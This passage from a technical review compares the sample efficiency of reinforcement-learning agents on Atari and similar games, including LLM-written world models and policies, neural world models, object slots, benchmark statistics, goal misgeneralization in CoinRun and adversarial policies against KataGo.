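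PoE-World quickly learned something useful about Pong but did not learn to play well. Its score of −12 means it lost by about 21 points to 9. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it, then went on to win its games comfortably. PoE-World's rules transferred better than PPO's skill to an altered game with three balls. PoE-World's score dropped by only about one point, because a rule about what happens when a ball meets a paddle applies equally to three balls. PPO, which had trained for 20 million steps on ordinary Pong before practising the altered version, lost almost 16 points but still scored far higher than PoE-World.

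The result in Montezuma's Revenge looks more dramatic, although 100 points is only the reward for picking up the first key. The two agents also had different information. PoE-World's planner had the goal of touching the key, and the demonstration, which never scored, had shown how the main objects behave. PPO had to reach the key by chance before it could learn that the key earned points, like the agent that presses random buttons on the combination lock. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that they do not address exploration or learning what earns reward. Their result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn how a complicated game works from very little play, but it does not solve the exploration problem that makes this game so hard for PPO.

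The agent was also less reliable than its score of 100 in the table suggests. It collected the key in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the altered one. It still scored 100 because the team ran the planner three times on each world model and counted the repeats as part of training. Without the constraints, only two of nine attempts succeeded on each game.

Such a world model can be used to train a policy as well as to plan. Pretraining PPO in PoE-World's simulation reduced the number of real steps it needed to do better than random play from a million to about 200,000. The resulting agent has readable rules in its world model and an ordinary neural network as its policy.

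### How an agent can score with inaccurate predictions

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that PoE-World predicted only 0.3% of next states correctly in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 48.7% for its own method, in which a language model writes a single complete program for the game. The 0.3% figure seems inconsistent with the ability of PoE-World's agent to fetch the key.

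Part of the explanation is that the test is very strict. Dong and colleagues held one button for eight frames, both in the world model and in the real game, and counted a prediction as correct only if the player ended up on the same pixel. Small errors accumulate over eight frames. If a model were exactly right on each frame 48% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would be right after eight frames 0.3% of the time. Scoring 48.7% after eight frames would require about 91% accuracy per frame. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' own test on frames from random play, PoE-World predicted the entire next observation correctly 31% of the time and got 76% of the individual properties of moving objects right.

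The figures also depend on which actions the test covers. PoE-World's own planner did not finish an episode in the time Dong and colleagues allowed, so they had a language model choose the actions, and the 0.3% was measured on those actions. When four other language models chose the actions, PoE-World scored between 7% and 13%, and Mind-Studio between 0% and 66%. Mind-Studio's language model also received a file, which PoE-World lacked, with the coordinates of the maze walls and rules such as that touching a skull is fatal. Without this file, the one-step accuracy of the programs written by the main model fell from 46% to 24%. PoE-World's predictions were probably worse than Mind-Studio's, but the gap between 0.3% and 48.7% exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

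A planner can choose well without exact predictions, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Suppose a ladder is 40 pixels to the right, and the player walks 3 pixels per step while the world model predicts 2. After eight steps the prediction is off by 8 pixels, so the model would score 0% on the strict test. But it still correctly predicts that walking right, not left, brings the player closer to the ladder. The agent then sees the player's actual position and can plan again from there, so the error does not keep growing. Precision matters more at the edge of a platform, where a few pixels can decide whether the player lands or dies. That may be one reason about half of PoE-World's attempts failed.

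In Dong and colleagues' results, accuracy and success are only loosely connected. They divided the route through the first room of Montezuma's Revenge into eight subgoals. With their main language model choosing the actions, the agent reached five subgoals using either Mind-Studio's or PoE-World's predictions. It still reached only five when it could look ahead in the real game, where every prediction is correct, so something other than the world model must have limited it, most likely the language model's planning. With Claude 4 Sonnet choosing the actions, the agent reached all eight by looking ahead in the real game, but only five with either world model. Across 56 comparisons in four games, the more accurate source of predictions led to a better result in 16, an equal result in 28 and a worse one in 12. Dong and colleagues call accuracy a useful proxy for success, but they count the ties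 in its favour, and without them the margin is narrow.

The reverse can also happen, as Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows with a small board game. One of its rules settles unfinished games by comparing the players' remaining material. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program that lacked the rule reproduced a sample of random games perfectly, and was more than 98% accurate on the positions that its planner examined. Yet the agent that used it won only 40.4% of its games, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% for one with the correct rules. The probability that a sample of N random games never triggers the rule is

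(1 − 0.025)^N

or about 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. Testing a program on random play is therefore a poor way to find out whether it lacks a rare but decisive rule.

Aguilar Martín also gave the language models more examples, including some that showed the missing rule in action, but the models did not infer it. They turned the written rules into code and left out whatever the description had omitted. Language models therefore cannot be relied on to discover how a world works from observation alone, although WorldCoder did learn how the teleporters worked from play.

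### Code to Control and programs that act

A world model can serve many goals, but it has to describe much that may not matter for a given goal. A programmatic policy can ignore everything that does not affect its next action, but Tang and colleagues point out that it does not readily carry over to a new goal.

In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes policies for six Atari games. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the list of possible actions, a generic instruction, and the position, size and velocity of each object on the screen. It writes a Python function that takes the current state and returns an action. After the function plays one episode, the model receives a record of what happened and the score, then revises the code. This continues for 20 episodes. Each revision starts from the latest program, even if an earlier one was better, but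 the system keeps a copy of the best.

In one Pong run, a program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and held still when it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8. The record of the game showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the model changed the target to

predicted height = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity

and reduced the margin to 4 pixels. The next game ended at +18. Suppose the ball is 100 pixels from the top of the screen and moving down by 4 per step, and the paddle is at 110. The old program would move the paddle up, because it is 10 pixels below the ball. The new one expects the ball at 120 and moves the paddle down. It is simpler than a rule that works out where the ball will cross the paddle's line, since it looks only five steps ahead and takes no account of bounces. Most people could work out its next move by hand, so this policy is simulatable.

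The system found this program after seven calls to the language model and 25,312 environment steps. PPO scored higher in Pong, but only after training for 20 million steps, almost 800 times as many. With 20 million steps, PPO also scored higher in Breakout and Freeway, while the written programs scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. When PPO had only 100,000 steps, the programs outscored it in all six games. They also outscored WorldCoder in all six. PoE-World, which Ahmed and colleagues ran only on Pong, scored −17 there, several points below the score its own developers reported.

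The finished programs are also fast. They took 11 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 77 for PPO's network and 46,000 for planning with WorldCoder's model. A language model that chose every move itself took 1.3 seconds per move, which is far too slow for a real-time game.

Ahmed and colleagues used a variant of the method for simulated robots, which need a continuous force at each joint instead of a button press. The language model defined 14 quantities that might be relevant, such as forward speed or the angle of the body, and a random search found how strongly each should affect each joint. On six of ten tasks, this did better than a planner that had access to the true simulator, so even a perfect world model would not have let that planner match it on those tasks. High scores did not always mean good movement. The simulated humanoid earned most of its reward by staying upright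 and finished slightly behind where it had started.

### Keeping the program and changing the physics

Ahmed and colleagues used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, to test whether a policy written as a program still works when the game changes. Three runs on the ordinary game each produced a program. A typical run took about 21,000 steps, and its program kept the bird alive for the full 20,000 steps of the test. PPO needed 2 million steps to reach a comparable level.

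They then changed the physics in eight ways. All three programs still survived the full test without changes when gravity was stronger, when it increased partway through the game, when air resistance slowed the bird, and when the gaps were narrower. Where a program failed, the team kept its code and adjusted only its numbers, such as the distance at which the bird starts to react to a pipe. This restored full survival in three of five cases and lengthened survival in the other two. It did not restore successful play when gravity was reversed, because a bird that falls upwards needs different logic.

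Separating the logic from the numbers is useful because the numbers can be adjusted using a small amount of new play, without calling the language model again. But a program can also keep working after a change simply because its safety margins are large. The tests cover only the written programs, so they do not show that a neural policy would have done worse.

### What the agents did not have to learn

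All these agents depend on something else to find the objects. PoE-World and Code to Control get object positions from OCAtari. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that OCAtari missed some objects and misplaced the edges of others, so they had to correct its output by hand for each game. They say this made it infeasible to run their agent on the full set of Atari games, which is why they tested only two. Although the agent learns from 3,000 steps, using it on a new game also requires this manual work.

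In *Finite Automata Extraction*, Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar (2025) tried to do without a ready-made detector. Their system learns from video which small images recur on the screen, then searches for a short program that describes how each one behaves. They tested it on a simplified Pac-Man with an 8-by-8 map and a single ghost. Two of the four programs it learned were correct, and it missed the ordinary pellets because they were too small. In River Raid, it had trouble with objects that were rare or that covered a varying number of grid squares. The system did not use a language model to write its programs. A better program writer might have done more with the same images, but it could not have supplied a rule about pellets that the system never detected.

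The designers also supplied more of the structure than the phrase "written by a language model" suggests. In PoE-World, they wrote the function that checks whether two objects are touching and the planner that bases every plan on contact. In Code to Control, they used the prompt to tell the language model to anticipate, warn it that a policy based on current positions will act too late, and suggest using velocities. The change from chasing the ball to predicting its path therefore applied advice the model had already received, though the model still had to detect that its program didn't follow the advice and turn that advice into working code.

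Code to Control also reports the best score from each run. Of its 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best program found so far in the same run, and more than a quarter scored at least 25% less than the episode just before. Taking the maximum of 20 noisy results inflates any method's score. If a program's score varied randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, its best score in 20 games would be about +9 on average. The improvement of 26 points in Pong is probably too large to be luck, and the code shows an obvious reason for it, but luck could more easily explain smaller differences in other games. Testing the chosen program on a fresh set of games would be fairer. The step count has a similar problem, since nobody could know that the seventh program was the best until the run was over. At the same rate, the full 20 episodes would have taken roughly 70,000 to 85,000 steps, which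 is still tiny compared with 20 million.

The language models probably knew these games already, and this is the hardest objection to settle. Even if the prompt does not name Pong, a list of objects that includes a player and a ball is a strong hint. PoE-World's object list includes ladders, ropes and conveyor belts, whose names alone suggest how they behave, but EMPA's human competitors saw only plain coloured blocks.

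Tang and colleagues' comparison with direct play partly answers the question of how much the model relies on memory to write these programs. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that their language model scored −17 in Pong when it chose each move itself, although it had the same background knowledge as when it wrote the winning program. Knowing about Pong was clearly not enough to play it well. But a model might recall a good Pong program and still be bad at choosing one move at a time, so this result doesn't show that the model relied little on memory when it wrote the program.

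Disguising a familiar game does not completely solve the problem either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tests of language models playing tic-tac-toe under reworded but equivalent rules. The models often recognised the game when the disguise was mild, and in those cases they might have been using remembered strategies. They recognised it much less often under heavier disguises but could often still adapt their play, which suggests that they were not relying on memory alone.

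New games are a better test because a language model cannot have memorised them. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on ten games, four of them invented for the study. A language model wrote a world model for each game, and tree search used it to choose moves. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. The results on the new games show that the method does not depend on having seen a particular game before. However, the language model received a written description of the rules and records of random play, so the experiment shows that it can translate unfamiliar rules into working code, which is easier than discovering them from a few minutes of play. A stricter test would use a newly invented game with meaningless names for the objects and no description of the rules.

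## How far neural agents have closed the gap, with and without object structure

Even without a language model's knowledge or ready-made object positions, the better neural agents on Atari 100k beat the human reference in a quarter to a half of the 26 games. They can learn from far less experience than DQN, which had 500 times as much, though in some games they still learn almost nothing in two hours of play. Most of the improvement came from prediction, search and heavier reuse of stored experience. Some researchers have also added object structure, with less consistent results.

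### Practising inside a neural world model

Many later agents build on DreamerV3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyMoDreamer*, describe its world model before adding to it. Its core is three functions:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The hidden state h summarises what has happened so far. The encoder q compresses the new image o into a code z, made of 32 symbols that can each take 32 values. The code holds at most 160 bits, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The predictor p predicts a probable code from h alone. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

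Training pushes the code to contain enough information to redraw the image, and pushes the prediction ẑ towards the code the encoder then produces. The network therefore learns from every image, even when the reward is zero.

The agent practises by starting from a recorded moment, as SimPLe did, and using p to predict the codes that follow. At each step, it chooses an action, computes the next hidden state, and receives a predicted code and reward. Unlike SimPLe, it doesn't need to generate images. The imagined steps let the agent try actions it didn't originally take and credit earlier moves for later rewards, but they add no new information about the game.

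World models can miss small objects. Pong's ball covers so few pixels that a model can leave it out and still redraw the image almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues tried adding a penalty for errors around the ball, which they located with a segmentation program. They trained five kinds of world model on the same recorded play, froze them and trained new policies inside them. With the penalty, the average score in real Pong rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3's model and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's. Scores also rose for TWISTER's and Simulus's models but stayed at −21 for STORM's. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using results from this same test, which somewhat overstates its benefit, and all the policies still lost on average.

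### Searching ahead and replaying more

Like MuZero, EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2 use a learned model to search before each move. They train the hidden state more directly than MuZero does, by making the predicted next state resemble the encoding of the actual next image.

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain how the second version concentrates its search on promising moves. With eight candidate moves and 48 simulations, for example, it could simulate each move twice and drop the worse half. It could then simulate each of the remaining four moves four times, and each of the last two eight times. The agent also uses the search to estimate how good a position is:

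V(s) = average over simulations of (discounted predicted rewards + γᴴ × estimated value of the final state)

H is the number of steps in the simulation. An average over many simulated futures varies less than the outcome of a single game, but it is only as accurate as the model. The agent relies on recorded rewards instead early in training, when the model is poor.

BBF has no world model and gains from a larger network and more training on each recorded step. If an agent makes eight updates per environment step, each on a batch of 32 stored steps, it trains on every stored step 256 times on average. This much reuse can make a network fit its earliest experience too closely and adapt badly afterwards, so BBF periodically resets part of the network and retrains it on the stored data. The title of the 2023 BBF paper includes the phrase "human-level Atari with human-level efficiency", but whether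 that claim holds depends on how one averages the games.

An agent can also benefit from prediction without practising in a simulation. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model-free agent to also predict the next observation. Across 87 tasks, including Atari 100k, the agent matched or beat leading model-based agents with much less training time. This suggests that much of a world model's benefit may come from what the network learns by predicting, which would help explain how an agent can play well even when its model is a poor simulator.

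### What the Atari 100k averages hide

The first five rows below come from Zhang and colleagues' table. The last two come from *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces EASimulus, an extension of Simulus. The last column gives the number of games in which each agent scores above the human reference.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
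| DreamerV3 | 125% | 49% | 7 |
| STORM | 126.7% | 58.4% | 9 |
| OC-STORM (adds objects to STORM) | 134.8% | 43.8% | 12 |
| DIAMOND | 146% | 37% | 11 |
| DyMoDreamer | 156.6% | 71.3% | 13 |
| Simulus | 160.9% | 73.7% | 12 |
| EASimulus | 181.8% | 77.3% | 12 |

All seven means are above 100%, but no agent beats the human reference in more than half of the games. A few very high scores raise the means. DyMoDreamer scores about 780% in Boxing, 750% in Krull and 610% in Gopher, and these three games contribute more than half of its mean. Its mean over the other 23 is about 84%. The human reference in Boxing is only 12 points, so a raw score of 94 becomes about 780% when normalised. In Chopper Command, DyMoDreamer scores slightly below random play.

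The median is less sensitive to such outliers, but with 26 games it is just the average of the 13th and 14th best scores. For DyMoDreamer, these are 113% in Kung Fu Master and 40% in Battle Zone, which average about 76%, slightly more than the published median of 71.3%. If the agent had beaten the human reference in one more game, its median would have been above 100%.

Some researchers therefore use other averages. The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and by this measure EASimulus reaches 100.4%. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, add a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the games an agent plays badly:

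1 / average of [1 / (score + 0.1)]

An agent that scores 800% in one game and 10% in another has an ordinary mean of 405% but a harmonic mean of only 20%, while one that scores 150% and 50% has means of 100% and 75%. JEDI has a mean similar to DIAMOND's but does well in different games, and it trains in 38 hours instead of 98. However, JEDI's reported score for each game comes from the better of two training settings, which favours it in the comparison.

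Results for the same agent also vary between papers. Peng and colleagues used a different implementation of DreamerV3 and report a mean of 115% and a median of 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scores 3,377 in Frostbite and −4 in Pong, while Peng and colleagues report 252 and 17.1. A difference of ten percentage points between means from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. The improvement from Simulus to EASimulus is more convincing because the same team ran both agents five times per game.

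Neither table includes BBF or agents that search ahead, such as EfficientZero, so the tables cannot show which neural agent learns most from two hours of play.

Exploration remains difficult even for agents with high mean scores. In Freeway, the player earns nothing until it has crossed the whole road, which a random policy almost never does. Zhang and colleagues made DyMoDreamer's choices nearly deterministic for this game alone, but it still scored 6.4, compared with 30 for the human reference. EASimulus reached 32.4 in Freeway but only 100 in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571.

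### Adding motion without adding objects

DyMoDreamer and EASimulus are both based on the assumption that change is important, and neither divides the scene into objects. DyMoDreamer compares each image with the previous one, marks the pixels that differ and slightly widens the marked areas. It then encodes this part of the image separately and includes the result in its predictions. In Pong, this highlights the ball and paddles without identifying them.

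EASimulus predicts which parts of its input will change as well as the next image. When too much changes at once, as when a new scene appears, it stops training on these predictions. On six games, removing change prediction lowered the mean score by about 40 percentage points.

DyMoDreamer assumes that changes between consecutive images show what matters, which is truer of some games than others. In Battle Zone, the player sees a moving landscape, so many of the changes are irrelevant. DyMoDreamer's score there rose from 16,240 to 20,351 when it instead compared each image with an average of several recent ones. Designers may therefore have to adapt even this simple structure to the game.

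### How object slots work

A slot is a list of numbers that a network reserves for one object. At each location in the image, the slots' shares add up to one, so when one slot takes a larger share of the ball, less is left for the others. The network can learn this division without labeled objects by learning to reconstruct the image from its slots.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use slots in an agent called STICA. Each slot produces a small picture and a mask that shows where the picture belongs. A separate code holds the unchanging background. The full image is

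Σₖ maskₖ × pictureₖ + background mask × background

The masks add up to one at every pixel. If the ball's mask is 0.9 at some pixel and the background's is 0.1, nine-tenths of the colour there comes from the ball's picture.

The world model then has to predict how the objects affect one another. ObjectZero, the agent that Vakhitov and colleagues built, does this with two small networks:

sᵢ′ = node(sᵢ, a, Σ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a))

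The sum covers every other object j. The edge network calculates how object j affects object i, and the node network combines these effects with object i's own state to predict its next state, sᵢ′. All objects share the same two networks, so what the networks learn from one collision can apply to another.

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, go further in their system, FIOC-WM. It separates an object's constant properties c, such as colour or mass, from its changing ones d, such as position and velocity. Leaving out random noise, the prediction is

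dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

Here the sum covers only the objects currently interacting with i. The system learns which objects these are, and the set can change at every step. This resembles the factored tasks in which each variable depends on only a few others, except that the agent has to discover the dependencies itself.

### Whether the objects helped

OC-STORM is the most direct test of object structure on Atari 100k, because it adds object features to an existing agent. People mark objects in sample images, a pretrained vision network tracks them, and the world model receives both the object features and the whole image. The published mean human-normalized score rises from 126.7% to 134.8%, while the median falls from 58.4% to 43.8%.

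The fall in the median is probably misleading. The individual game scores that Zhang and colleagues list for STORM give a median of about 43% and a mean of about 122%. On those scores, adding objects hardly changes the median, and the number of games above the human reference rises from 9 to 12. OC-STORM scores higher than STORM in 15 games and lower in 10, a split that could easily be due to chance. It does better in Breakout (53 points against 16) and Pong (20.6 against 11), where a few small objects matter, but much worse in Gopher and Battle Zone. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran STORM with its official code and got a mean of 114.2%, which is 12.5 points below the published figure. That difference is larger than the reported gain from objects.

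STICA gives stronger evidence on tasks with many objects. In eight simulated navigation tasks, where an agent has to reach a target or press the right button among obstacles, its average return was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3. It did worse than DreamerV3 in the simplest task (13.63 against 19.13). In another task, which required pushing a particular object to a goal, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 16% for DreamerV3. Each result is an average of only three runs.

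On two of the navigation tasks, Nishimoto and Matsubara found that an object-based world model alone brought only a marginal gain. Performance improved noticeably when the policy and value networks also worked with separate objects, and substantially when those networks learned a relevance score for each object and used it to scale their attention. If two objects would otherwise get equal attention and their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times as much. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causal attention, but the scores measure how much a decision depends on an object and do not come from tests of cause and effect.

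Feng and colleagues similarly found that performance depends on how the agent uses the objects. On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, FIOC-WM succeeded 81% of the time. Success fell to 63% when the agent treated every object as interacting with every other, and to 58% without the high-level policy, which chooses the next interaction, such as arm with kettle and then kettle with stove. Merging the objects' constant and changing properties lowered success by only four percentage points.

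FIOC-WM also did better than agents without object structure on several tests with new combinations of properties or skills. On Libero with new combinations of properties, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 69% for TD-MPC2 and 59% for DreamerV3. On a simpler pushing and switching task, however, TD-MPC2 reached 95% and FIOC-WM 91%. FIOC-WM relied on recordings made by trained policies and on vision networks pretrained on other data. With recordings of random actions instead, its success on Libero fell from 81% to 64%. Some of its apparent efficiency therefore comes from experience gathered beforehand.

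Vakhitov and colleagues tested what slots add to one of the strongest neural methods, EfficientZero's second version. Their agent, ObjectZero, keeps that method's search procedure but replaces its whole-image networks with slots and the networks described above. In two robot tasks, touching a target object and lifting a block, ObjectZero learned about as fast as the original, so slots did not reduce the experience it needed. Its slot encoder had also trained beforehand on images from random play in the same environment. ObjectZero did better than the other object-based agents, though in some cases only slightly.

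### Modules for tasks and symbolic guides

*Mixture-of-World Models* describes a single agent that learns all 26 Atari games, with modules assigned to games rather than to objects in a scene. It has several image encoders, 12 expert networks that predict what happens next, and one shared network. During a warm-up period, the system groups games whose training updates move the weights in similar directions and gives each group an encoder. A learned code for each game selects the experts.

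The agent's mean score was 110.4%, close to the 114.2% of 26 separate STORM agents, and it took up half the storage. It still used 100,000 steps in every game, so it saved storage but not experience. The modules made joint learning possible, since a single STORM model given only a code for each game failed to learn effectively. A person can see which experts the agent uses for Pong, but the experts have no names or descriptions of what each has learned.

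Designers can also leave the neural agent as it is and guide its learning with symbols. One way is to use a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task. For a task with a locked door, the stages might be "no key", "has key" and "door open". Events such as picking up the key move the machine to the next stage, and each move can give the agent a reward. The agent receives the current stage as an extra input.

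In the combination lock with 20 positions, random play takes about a million episodes to earn the first reward. If a reward machine gives a single reward for passing the tenth position, random play earns it about once in 1,024 episodes. If the agent then repeats those ten presses reliably, it needs about another 1,024 episodes to open the lock, or roughly 2,000 in total. This reduction depends on the designer knowing that the tenth position is on the way to success.

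The stages also let the agent reuse more of its experience. Walking down a corridor leads to the same room whether or not the agent has the key, so the agent can learn about both stages from one recorded step.

Logical rules can transfer knowledge from an easy version of a task to a harder one. An agent that has mastered a small maze might supply the rule "if you hold the key and are next to the door, open it". In a larger maze, the rule makes that action more likely while the network keeps learning. If rules raise the chance of the right action from 25% to 70% at each of ten decisions, the agent gets all ten right about 30,000 times as often. A wrong rule makes the right action less likely, so the agent must be able to override it.

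A person can read the reward machine or the rules and see what the designer encouraged. But the network still chooses the actions, and it may have learned something else as well.

### Too many pairs and unclear objects

A model that computes the effect of every object on every other needs K × (K − 1) calculations for K objects, which is 20 for five objects, 90 for ten and 2,450 for fifty. This adds computation but not environment steps. FIOC-WM predicts effects only between objects that interact, but it still has to check every pair to identify which ones do. The number of possible sets of interactions grows exponentially, so its high-level policy handles only one or two objects at a time.

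Designers usually also have to choose the number of slots in advance. If there are too few, one slot has to represent several objects. Vakhitov and colleagues consider the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects a major barrier to using ObjectZero in the real world. Some scenes have no single correct division. A robot folding laundry might need to treat a shirt as one object, as two sleeves and a body, or as a surface with folds, depending on what it does next.

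### What a person can read in a slot

Slots make it easier to see how an agent divides up a scene. Their masks can show that one slot covers the target and another covers an obstacle, or that one slot has wrongly merged the two. DreamerV3's single code is not divided this way.

The contents of a slot are still hard to interpret. In STICA, each slot holds 16 symbols, each with eight possible values, and none of the symbols has a stated meaning. Researchers can test whether a slot contains a property such as position by trying to calculate it from the slot with a simple weighted sum, as Feng and colleagues did in a world of coloured shapes. They found that grouping image features into objects generally made position and velocity easier to recover, but tended to make colour and shape harder to recover until the system separated constant properties from changing ones.

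STICA's attention maps also show which objects affect its decisions. In Nishimoto and Matsubara's examples, the value network attends only to the target, while the policy network also attends somewhat to other objects. A person can see from this that an obstacle may influence the next move, but not whether the agent will pass it on the left or right. Slots therefore make an agent somewhat decomposable but not simulatable.

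Parts of an agent's internal representation may not contain what their designers intended. Zhang and colleagues designed one part of DyMoDreamer's representation to capture movement and expected the other to concentrate on what stays still. When they made separate images from the two parts for Boxing, the opponent, who moves around the ring, appeared mainly in the part meant for what stays still.

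## What inspection of an opaque agent can and cannot show

Designers who divide an agent into parts can at least check whether each part holds what they intended. An agent that stores everything in one network's weights has no such parts, so people can only find out how it chooses its actions after training, by changing the game and watching how the agent responds or by studying the numbers inside the network.

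### Why weights are hard to read

Reordering the 200 intermediate units in the small Pong network does not change how it plays, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A unit's position in the list therefore means nothing, and two equally good networks from separate training runs need not contain matching units.

Knowledge can also be spread over several units, each of which serves several purposes. Suppose two units have to record which of three objects are on the screen. For each object present, the network adds a pair of numbers to the units' activations (the numbers the units put out):

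ball (1, 0), ladder (−0.5, 0.87), enemy (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit checks for a ladder by multiplying the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. The sum is about 1 if only the ladder is present, and about −0.5 if only the ball or only the enemy is. The network can therefore tell the objects apart, even though the first of the original two units responds to all three objects and neither of the original two units stands for the ladder. However, the network cannot distinguish a screen with all three objects from an empty one, because their activations cancel out.

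Researchers call this superposition. It was long the leading explanation for units that seem to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now thinks the field misread this evidence. People could make sense of almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99% to 100%. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the responses examined had one main job and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

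Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that people can describe units briefly and predict when they respond. Another group, Shone and Dunlap (2026), provides some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used single units of language models to detect harmful text. The units generally beat a keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

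This work concerns image and language models, so it may not apply to agents that learned games from reward. If it does, these agents would be more decomposable than most researchers had assumed. They would still not be simulatable, because nobody can follow thousands or millions of units by hand, even if the units are well labelled.

### The coin at the end of the level

A list of what every unit responds to would also not show which responses determine the agent's actions. A high score doesn't show this either, because an agent can earn the same reward by using different cues.

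In CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

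*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, so more levels of that kind could not have separated the two. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

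Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of those levels, ignoring it costs

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

or less than 1% of the total reward. Someone who saw only that an agent had earned 99% of the possible reward could not tell whether it was looking for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar remedy. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere.

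The remedy was harder to apply in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area. In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both colour and shape had identified the goal equally well in training, so a person could have learned which one the agent preferred only by offering it the choice.

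These failures matter for sample efficiency because the agents had plenty of experience but needed a little of a different kind. To supply that experience, someone first had to suspect the problem.

The CoinRun agent's network has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actions following a direction and the reward estimates depending on a location. An inspector who examined only the reward estimates would have misjudged what the agent was heading for.

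### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar faults in Atari agents by making the games simpler. A drop in score on a harder game might only mean that the game is harder, but added difficulty cannot explain a drop on an easier one. The researchers changed values in the simulated console's memory to stop all the cars in Freeway, hold the ice floes in Frostbite still, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo.

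About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Their average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. The agents had trained for 200 million frames per game, or 50 million steps. IMPALA, the deep reinforcement learning agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

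The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. People played the changed version last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents got no further training. On a broader set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every agent's average still fell significantly, though IMPALA's stayed above the human reference.

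Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". They have direct evidence of one shortcut in Pong, where the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. In other games, a lower score is harder to interpret. A Freeway agent that has never seen a stationary car may fail because the images are unfamiliar, whatever cue it normally uses. The experiment shows that the agent's skill is narrower than its score suggests, but it doesn't explain why.

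### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

People had to think of each of those changes, but a computer can also search for situations in which an agent fails. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attackers did not play Go well in general, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones.

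Strong human players can learn this trick and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. It also works against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker never trained against, so the fault is unlikely to be specific to one set of weights. KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, so if it never built such traps, it got no practice in escaping them.

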